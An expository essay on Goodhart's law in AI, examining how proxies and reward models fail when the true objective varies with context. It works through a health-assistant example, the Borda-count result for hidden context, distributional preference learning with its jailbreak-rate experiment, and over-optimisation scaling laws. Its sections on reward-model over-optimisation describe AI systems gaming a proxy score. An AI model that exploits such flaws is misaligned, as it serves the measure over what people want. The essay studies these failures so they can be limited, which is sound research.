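# Goodhart's law when the true objective changes with context

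## Goodhart's law and objectives that vary with context

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a poor guide once someone uses it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, and writers on education, public administration, statistics and artificial intelligence have since used it. What people want often depends on the situation, on who is asking or on that person's job, but most writers on AI assume that people want one unchanging thing and that the measure misses it by some margin. It is much less clear what the usual remedies for the law achieve when the objective varies.

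Goodhart's law came out of a disappointing experience with monetary policy. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of his conference paper, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so each bank that adopted targets set them for a monetary aggregate, a particular measure of the money in the economy. They chose the aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account carried by a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalled that by 1975 many of these statistical relationships had broken down, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had picked as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference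 in Sydney, he remarked that an observed regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He wrote that he had meant the line half as a joke and had only limited empirical observation to support it.

The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*, put it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version leaves out the economics, so it applies to exam results as well as money. The goal stayed the same in Goodhart's own case, which is easy to miss in either version. Central banks wanted to control inflation both before they chose their targets and after the targets failed, and only the link between the monetary aggregate and inflation had disappeared.

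### Proxies and over-optimisation

The true objective is what the people concerned want from a system. A proxy is a measurable stand-in that someone optimises instead, usually because the true objective is too slow, costly or vague to measure. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further gains on the proxy lower the true objective. For example, a school that starts teaching towards a short test may at first teach more of the subject, but over-optimisation begins when practising test technique takes time away from teaching the subject.

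This can happen even when the proxy and the objective were well correlated beforehand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that if a proxy M and a target V are positively correlated in some reference population, the policy with the highest expected M need not have the highest expected V. The correlation describes outcomes that occurred, but the policy that maximises M may produce outcomes that were very rare in that population. The analysis adds that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make matters worse.

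Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common source of proxies in language model training. People compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which makes that score the proxy.

### Four mechanisms and one goal

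*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies four ways that relying on a proxy can go wrong, and most later work on AI starts from this classification. In its model, a regulator (whoever makes the choice) selects among possible states of the world. A function G(s) gives the value of the true goal in each state s. The regulator does not know G well enough to act on it and so relies on a proxy M(s), for example by admitting only states in which M exceeds some threshold.

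In regressional Goodhart, choosing states with a high proxy score M also selects for errors that raise M. Suppose that M = G + noise, where the goal value G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. A state that scores 4 on the proxy then has an expected goal value of only 2. Picking the highest score is still the best available policy in this case, even though the goal value is, on average, lower than the score.

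In extremal Goodhart, the search for a high M reaches states unlike those in which the relation between M and G was observed. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, wind speed follows one relation to height near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned correctly at low altitude fails higher up. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. They consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because the change can come suddenly as a system grows.

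Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected with it, in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

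In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals react to the regulator's choice of proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly legendary story of colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The damage from optimising a proxy depends on the kind of error it contains. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model where the proxy equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, only a very weak form of the law holds. If it follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, the proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimisation remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail, a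 case it calls "benign Goodhart". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than an agent with no information. A modest proxy can still be useful if the agent's capability is limited tightly enough.

All of these results, and all four mechanisms, compare the proxy with one fixed goal, written as G, V, or r* (for the true reward) depending on the paper. A fixed goal can still take account of context, because a state s can include the circumstances, so a single function G(s) can give the same answer a high value on one occasion and a low value on another. The notation is harder to apply to a state whose value nobody has yet settled, or to two people who want different things, since it contains one regulator with one goal.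 Some writers doubt that people have any single G.

### Three ways in which a target can vary

Let the true objective u(a, c) be the value of action a in context c. The context is anything outside the action that changes which action is best, such as the situation, the user, the user's role, the place or the time. Context matters when it reverses the order of two actions, so that a is better than b in one context and worse in another. If every action were worth five points less at night, the best action would stay the same, and choosing it would not require knowing the time.

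The same person can want different things in different situations. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) points out that the same question to an AI system can be a harmless request for information, a matter of someone's privacy, a request for something like medical advice, or the first step of a risky action with an external tool. A person who wants a full and quick reply to the harmless version would, on reflection, want a more guarded reply to the risky version, without having changed their mind.

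Different people or roles can also want different things in the same situation. A pharmacist and a worried parent may type identical words about a child's medicine and need different replies. Zhou and colleagues argue that disagreement among annotators (the people developers pay to judge a model's answers) may come from expertise, cultural background or professional norms, though it often looks like noise in the data. They argue that averaging the annotators' labels throws away information the system needs. They add that a request may also affect people outside the conversation, as when it concerns a third person's data or the public's safety.

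Finally, a concept that was clear in familiar situations can become ambiguous in new ones. Zhou and colleagues call words such as "helpful", "safe" and "fair" open-textured, meaning they have no fixed boundary across all domains. Fairness is their best example. People use the word without difficulty until someone has to write it as a formula, and then several reasonable formulas prove incompatible under realistic conditions. The word "emergency" could become ambiguous in the same way. It is clear enough when a patient describes chest pain, but much less clear when a wristband detects an alarming heart rhythm in someone who feels well.

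These cases call for different work. When the situation varies, the missing information usually exists and needs to be given to the system. When people or roles vary, it helps to know who is asking, but someone must also decide whose judgement counts when judgements conflict. When a concept is ambiguous, the people concerned may not have formed an answer yet.

In the ordinary case of Goodhart's law, which belongs to none of these groups, the goal stays constant and only its relation to the proxy changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they can withstand. Strong wind is still as destructive, and people still want to avoid the damage as much, but the reading no longer tracks it. Kai Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) puts such changes in a separate category, "generalization", when they are caused by a shift in the environment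 outside the system. He measures the relation between proxy and goal by the cosine of the angle between their directions of steepest improvement. A value of 1 means that the small step that most improves the proxy is also the best small step for the goal, and a negative value means that this step lowers the goal.

A rough way to distinguish the ordinary case of Goodhart's law from a varying objective is to ask whether a fully informed person's opinion of the same answer changes when the circumstances change. (To test for variation between people, the circumstances stay fixed and the person changes.) If the opinion stays the same and only the score has become unreliable, the solution is a better measure of the same thing. If the opinion changes, even a perfect measure of the old opinion will give the wrong result. If the concept is ambiguous, the person will not know what to say. In practice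 the cases will often be mixed, since a new situation can both make a measure less reliable and change what people want, but Zhou and colleagues are right to distinguish choosing the wrong objective for the context from misestimating the right one.

### The fixed-target remedies

Most proposals for limiting the effects of Goodhart's law in AI systems take one of three approaches. The first is to optimise less, either by stopping early or by using regularisation, which penalises the system for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model's behaviour before optimisation began. The second is reward uncertainty, in which the system keeps several candidate objectives and acts cautiously where they disagree. The third is a proxy constraint, a limit on a proxy or a side effect that the optimiser may not cross.

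Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, discusses close relatives of all three families: mild optimisation, a probability distribution over possible utility functions, and conservative strategies that stay inside a boundary around approved examples. It mainly warns that a powerful optimiser will find any flaw left in the definition of the remedy itself. This is a serious problem, but the article describes both the problem and the remedies in terms of a single V, the true values of the humans. The three families also assume a single objective, which is why the name fixed-target remedies suits them. A penalty for leaving the reference policy helps if that policy was already reasonably good. Caution over several candidate objectives helps if one of them is close to the truth, and a constraint helps if the limit is in the right place. When the objective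 varies, the relevant condition has to hold for the objective in every context in which people use the system.

### A constructed example

The following constructed example illustrates the effect of a varying target, using values chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. A health-information assistant receives questions about a medicine and can reply with a short answer (S), full dosing instructions (F), or the advice "seek care now" (R). Some questions are routine, and others come from people in an emergency. Full instructions are the most useful reply in a routine case, but they are dangerous in an emergency because the person stays at home reading them instead of seeking care.

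| Answer | Routine case | Emergency | Average if 90% of cases are routine | Average if half of cases are emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (short answer) | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | 4 |
| F (full dosing instructions) | 10 | −20 | 7 | −5 |
| R ("seek care now") | 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Best answer in each context | 10 (F) | 10 (R) | 10 | 10 |

Suppose 90% of the training data come from routine cases and the rest from emergencies, but the data do not record which are which. Even if the people who judged the answers knew the context, it is hidden from the model trained on their judgements. The pooled score of F is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, against 5.6 for S and 4.6 for R, so an assistant that maximises the pooled score gives full dosing instructions to everyone.

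If a hospital puts the assistant on its night line, where half the callers are in an emergency, F is worth −5 on average, S is worth 4 and R is worth 7, so the answer that won in training is now the worst of the three. A much smaller shift would also change which answer is best. If p is the share of emergencies, F is worth 10 − 30p, S is worth 6 − 4p and R is worth 4 + 6p. F is the best single answer only while p is below about 15%. S is best from there to 20%, and R is best above 20%.

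None of the four mechanisms is needed for this to happen. The pooled scores contain no noise, because F is worth exactly 7 on average in the training mix. F is a common kind of answer, not an extreme one, and nobody has manipulated anything. Measuring the average more accurately would not have helped. Even in the training mix, giving everyone F scores an average of 7 when 10 was possible. The entire 3-point shortfall comes from the one case in ten where F scores −20 and R would have scored 10.

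A context-conditioned objective, which takes the context as an input, selects F in routine cases and R in emergencies. It scores 10 in both mixes if the assistant can tell which case it is facing. The same table would work for variation between roles, with pharmacists in one column and frightened patients in the other. An ambiguous concept would not fit the table, which assumes that someone can say which column a case belongs in.

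Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this point for scoring rules that use a weighted sum of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and privacy risk. If each of two actions receives the same ratings in two contexts, the rule must rank the actions the same way in both. If a constraint that applies in only one context reverses the correct order there, the rule gets at least one context wrong, whatever its weights. The proof is only a few lines long. They note that a single score can still be adequate if it includes the circumstances on which the constraint depends, though the hard part is identifying those circumstances.

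## What a reward model learns when the context is missing

The health example averaged numerical values, such as 10 for full dosing instructions in a routine case. Developers who train a reward model rarely have such numbers, only records of which answer an annotator preferred. If those choices come from different contexts and the records omit the context, the fitted score merges them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that this merging follows a different rule from the averaging in the example.

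### From comparisons to one score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score u, and the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

The probability that an annotator chooses the higher-scoring option depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training fits the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If one annotator in ten chooses b, that choice counts in the fitted model as a mistake by someone who shares everyone else's scores.

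Siththaranjan and colleagues replace u(a) with u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, meaning anything that affected the judgement but never reaches the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, the date, the instructions the annotator was following or a passing error of judgement. In any one context the annotator picks the answer with the higher utility, so the share of choices that favour a over b is the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z). A 90–10 split looks the same in the data whether nine people in ten prefer a or everyone prefers a on nine occasions out of ten.

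The Borda count of an answer is the average probability that people prefer it to an answer drawn at random from the same set, with a comparison against itself counting as one half. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers exactly by their Borda counts if it is trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematical core of this result back to Zermelo.

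The proof uses the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, the number of comparisons each answer is predicted to win equals the number it won in the data. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

In the health example, annotators in routine cases prefer full instructions (F) to the short answer (S), and S to "seek care now" (R). In emergencies they reverse the whole order. If 90% of cases are routine, F beats each of the others 90% of the time, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or 0.77. The counts for S and R are 0.50 and 0.23. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these win rates gives scores of about 1.63 for F, 0 for S and −1.63 for R. The model then predicts that F will beat S 84% of the time and R 96% of the time. The true rate is 90% for both, so the model matches only their total.

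### Order without stakes

The Borda ranking in this mix happens to agree with expected utility, the average value of an answer over all contexts. This agreement depends on how good or bad each answer is in each context. It might not hold if full instructions in an emergency were worth −200 instead of −20 because more of the people who stayed at home to read them died.

| Answer | Borda count | Expected utility if F is worth −20 in an emergency | Expected utility if F is worth −200 in an emergency |
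|---|---|---|---|
| F (full dosing instructions) | 0.77 | 7 | −11 |
| S (short answer) | 0.50 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| R ("seek care now") | 0.23 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

F is now by far the worst choice on average, but its Borda count has not changed. An annotator in an emergency ranked F last before the change and still ranks it last, and a comparison records only which answer is preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is an answer's percentile among the alternatives, averaged over contexts. Percentile depends only on rank, so the worst of three answers has the same percentile whether it wastes a caller's time or leads to the caller's death.

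The Borda ranking also responds differently from expected utility as emergencies become more common. With the original values, F stops having the highest expected utility once emergencies pass about 15% of cases, but it keeps the highest Borda count until they reach half. If 30% of cases are emergencies, F is worth 1 on average and R is worth 5.8, but a reward model trained on comparisons from that mix still ranks F first. On the night line, where half the callers are in an emergency, all three answers tie with a Borda count of 0.50.

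The learned ranking matches expected utility when the hidden context behaves like ordinary noise. Let ε(a) be the amount by which the context moves answer a away from its average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rankings agree if these deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, and if the difference between two deviations is as likely to be positive as negative and can be arbitrarily small. A tired annotator who misjudges each answer by a random amount meets these conditions. An emergency violates them because it lowers F by 27 points from its average of 7 and at the same time raises R by 5.4 from its own average.

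A reward model can fail to rank options by expected utility even when, in every pair, most choices favour the option with the higher expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three options. The first is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and nothing in the rest, the second is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and the third is always worth 2. Their expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority favours the option with the higher value in every pair. But their Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the reward model ranks the second option above the first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same weakness in terms of voting theory, where the Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head to head.

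The third option in that example comes last on every measure, but if developers removed it, the first option would lead, because the second gets its high count from beating the third so often. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues point out that this matters for language models in particular, because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of paraphrases in the sample can change the learned scores.

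A better learning algorithm cannot solve the problem of stakes. The impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues (Theorem 3.4) applies to any algorithm that is given only comparisons from hidden contexts, however many, and returns one definite set of scores. The proof compares option a, which is always worth 0, with option b. In one world, b is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability, so it is better than a on average. In another, b is worth 1 or −3 with equal probability, so it is worse on average. People choose b half the time in both worlds, so the algorithm receives identical data and must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them.

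Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how much this can reduce average utility. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter η measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. They measure the loss by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility obtained. For a system that fully optimises a Bradley-Terry reward, this ratio grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². No method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, so part of the loss comes from the missing information and would remain under any rule.

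Ignoring stakes also has advantages. Under expected utility, a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, at the risk of blandness. That is defensible when people disagree about tone, but much harder to defend when the minority are people having a heart attack. Annotators can also gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, so even the recorded rankings may be unreliable once annotators know how developers will use them.

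In theory, if every hidden context ranks one behaviour above another, the learned reward keeps that order. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this consequence of the theorem. A crowd that disagrees about almost everything else could still pass on a shared aversion to injury. But the theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues in which a linear reward model ranks two answers in the wrong order, even though every annotator agrees about them, because other comparisons dominate the fit.

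### Estimating the spread

Comparisons show that judgements conflict even when they cannot show how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this in distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score, meant to describe how the answer's value varies with the hidden context.

They tried two versions. The mean-and-variance version models each answer's score as a bell curve with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). The probability that a beats b is then Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and training maximises the probability of the recorded choices. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced score values, so it does not assume a bell shape.

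More data do not remove this spread. If full instructions help in nine cases out of ten and endanger the caller in the tenth, a million more comparisons will only make the estimate of those proportions more precise. The spread would shrink if the reward model received the context as an input. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, by contrast, usually arises because each member saw limited data, so it should shrink as data accumulate.

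A risk-averse developer can then judge each answer by a low percentile of its distribution, so that an answer scores badly if it is terrible in some contexts. But the data are the same whether F is worth −20 or −200 in an emergency, so DPL must return the same distribution in both cases, and the developer cannot learn from it how terrible the answer is. Judging by a low percentile also still selects one answer for everyone, so the shortfall from ignoring the context remains.

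### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where each item is a conversation with two possible final replies from an assistant. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves does not receive the annotator's instruction as input, so the instruction is a hidden context.

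The context was not very well hidden in the original data. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so models trained on both halves could identify the type of prompt and judge replies accordingly. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the original instruction, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators. The relabelling makes the experiment a cleaner test of the theory, but the results are less useful for estimating how often the problem arises in practice, since developers do not normally alter their labels this way.

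They then fine-tuned reward models from Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. They tested these models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful reply above the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary test comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the reply that annotators judged more helpful.

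| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

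The harmless-only model rarely preferred a jailbroken reply, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model kept most of the helpfulness accuracy but preferred the harmful reply for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. DPL alone slightly increased that share. Adding risk aversion, which scores each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution, reduced it. A jailbroken reply tends to have a high average score and a wide spread, because it is very helpful by one standard and unacceptable by the other, so its score at the 1st percentile is low.

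DPL also measures how much the hidden context matters across a whole dataset, using r², the variance of the average scores across answers divided by that variance plus the average spread within each answer. A value of 1 would mean that the hidden context has no effect. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpful data, 0.77 on the harmless data and 0.53 on the combination. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing without any information about it. But 0.53 is the value for the combined data in one version and for the harmless data alone in the other, so a developer can use r² to compare datasets under one method but can't conclude much from a single value.

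These results are from small 2023 models. The experiment tested only how the models scored prepared replies, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave. The jailbreak rates do not describe current systems, but the theorem and the impossibility result do not depend on the model's size or age.

### Keeping the contexts apart

DPL discards the connection between one judgement and the next. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) consider this a serious flaw for tasks with several steps. Suppose one group of people likes steps A and B and dislikes C, while a second group of the same size has the opposite tastes. Each step pleases half the people, so DPL gives all three the same distribution. DPL then can't distinguish a plan made of A and B from one made of B and C, although one group likes both steps of the first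 plan and the other group likes neither.

Their alternative is to learn a set of complete reward functions. They treat each recorded comparison as a separate objective and look for Pareto-optimal candidates, meaning that no rival does at least as well on every comparison and better on some. If the data contain no noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal. The search shuffles the comparisons and goes through them one by one, discarding the candidates that get the current comparison wrong, unless all of them do. The remaining candidate joins the next generation. Repeated shuffles give priority to different comparisons, and so to different groups.

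On the same jailbreak test, averaging over the learned set of reward functions gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6%, against 25.1% for the standard combined model. Scoring by the tenth percentile lowered the rate to 15.0%, with a helpfulness accuracy of 65.7%, which is close to the best DPL result but no better. The stronger evidence for the method comes from a synthetic test with two groups, where it found a suitable reward function for each, while an older Bayesian method served only one. However, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues picked the function for each group using a small sample of comparisons known to come from that group, so the system still needs some information about the context.

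Several later proposals also replace the single reward with a family of rewards. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that each comparison comes from one of several subpopulations, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and uses the prompt to determine how much weight each subpopulation gets. This helps when the prompt contains a clue to the context, but not when a pharmacist and a parent type identical words. Other methods estimate each person's reward directly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each person's reward as a weighted combination of a few shared components, so fitting a new person requires only a short list of weights and very few comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a new person's reward function from a few examples of that person's choices. *AllotNet* (2026), designed for judgements about humanitarian aid,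 goes further and uses recorded facts to select among sets of weights, which amounts to giving the context explicitly.

Whether any of these can work depends on how developers collected the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person are enough under mild structural conditions. These results are compatible because both require several judgements known to come from the same source. In the health data, full rankings of R, S and F would show that some cases reverse the entire order, which isolated comparisons from different people would not. The rankings would still not show how much is at stake in an emergency. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time an annotator takes to decide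 might indicate how strongly the person feels.

Personal reward functions also handle differences between people better than differences between situations. A person's taste for short answers may last for years, but the same person can have a routine question on Monday and an emergency on Tuesday. Weights fitted to Monday's choices would then be wrong for the emergency.

### Reward models in unfamiliar domains

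A reward model may also be used in a context that none of its training data covered. Part of the resulting error is ordinary Goodhart's law, in which the goal stays the same but the score becomes less reliable. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some of the words in the answers with random ones, although nobody's preferences had changed. The survey also cites a reward model trained on the steps of mathematical solutions, which still worked in physics and chemistry but was considerably weaker in psychology and history. The standards for a good argument are also different in those two subjects, so the loss of accuracy probably comes from both a less reliable score and a changed goal.

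More varied training data helps with only some kinds of unfamiliarity. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to predict whether AI agents would succeed, using records of their work. Adding records from a second agent model improved predictions for an agent model it had never seen, from 0.795 to 0.835 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On unseen benchmarks, the trained model did no better than an encoder without this training, however many benchmarks the training had included. *RM-OPD* (2026), which combines specialist reward models from three domains into one, reports modest gains outside those domains. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 59.43% before training to 60.98%, but the combined model did worse than a simpler method on one test of creative writing.

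Law offers a more direct test of whether general preferences carry over to a profession. For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese, and humans checked which answer was better. Claude Opus 4.7, a general language model acting as judge, chose correctly 86.85% of the time. The best purpose-built reward model scored 78.25%, and several scored below 70%. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law, but in their results model size seems to explain much of the gap, since the purpose-built models were small. Qwen3-8B scored 75.69% as a general judge, and a reward model built on it scored 78.14%. Judges did much better when shown a reference answer, with Claude Opus 4.7 rising to 91.81%.

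Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, stated the context in the prompt instead of leaving it hidden. They took 1,097 tasks, generated four answers to each in different styles, and wrote a separate prompt for each answer that made it the right one. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for a terse, formal reply, and a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop called for a chatty one. The best of 24 reward models picked the better of two answers 69.97% of the time and the best of four about 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. So even with the context in the prompt, the reward models often ranked a wrong answer first. The preferences in this test concern style, and language models wrote most of the material, so the figures may not carry over to medical or legal judgements.

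## Optimising less hard: regularisation and early stopping

Developers train language models on scores from reward models, even though reward models make many mistakes. The simplest precaution is to optimise those scores less hard.

Developers check a reward model on the kinds of answers their language model already gives, so they know roughly how reliable the score is for those answers, but much less about its reliability for answers the model has never given. If training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, its answers remain similar to the ones developers checked, and at least part of the improvement in the score should be real. Developers can do this without knowing the true objective or how the proxy is wrong. The starting point is also usually worth keeping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that this kind of training starts from a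 strong model with many capabilities, so developers have a reason to prevent it from drifting too far.

### The penalty and its solution

Developers usually measure the distance from the reference policy π_ref by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x and possible answers y, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gave. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gave one time in ten is log 10, or 2.3 nats, away.

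Training then maximises the expected reward minus a penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A large β keeps the model close to the reference policy, and a small β lets it pursue the reward more freely. The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the choice of π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the solution as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward responses. If one answer scores a point more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, but only by a factor of 1.1 when β is 10. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however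 high its score.

Early stopping uses no penalty and simply halts training before the model has moved too far.

### Over-optimisation curves

To find out how much optimisation is too much, researchers need to measure the true objective repeatedly during training, which is expensive if it means asking people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-series language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

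They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the change in gold score fits

R = d(A − B d) for best-of-n, and
R = d(A − B log d) for reinforcement learning,

where A and B are constants fitted separately for each method. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n it peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to its starting level at d = A/B, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the corresponding ratio is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

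Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

In these experiments, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, and the explicit penalty only made that score settle earlier, as early stopping would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They also warn against using KL divergence as a general measure of optimisation, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n does, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

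Later work has found curves similar to those in these 2022 experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well too, although a quadratic in d had a similar error.

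A developer also needs to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive this amount from a simple model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. The developer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of K nats, averaged over prompts.

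Two limits cap the gain in expected true reward. Moving K nats away from a reference policy that ignores quality can raise the expected reward by at most σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so choosing among those answers can raise the expected reward by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The gain can't exceed the lower of the two limits, and Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow roughly as log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

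They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, 1,000 prompts and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Under this formula, more data helps slowly. If σ and p stay the same and the divergence budget is large enough, increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 11%.

All of these experiments use a scorer with one fixed opinion of each answer to each prompt, so a hidden context never enters.

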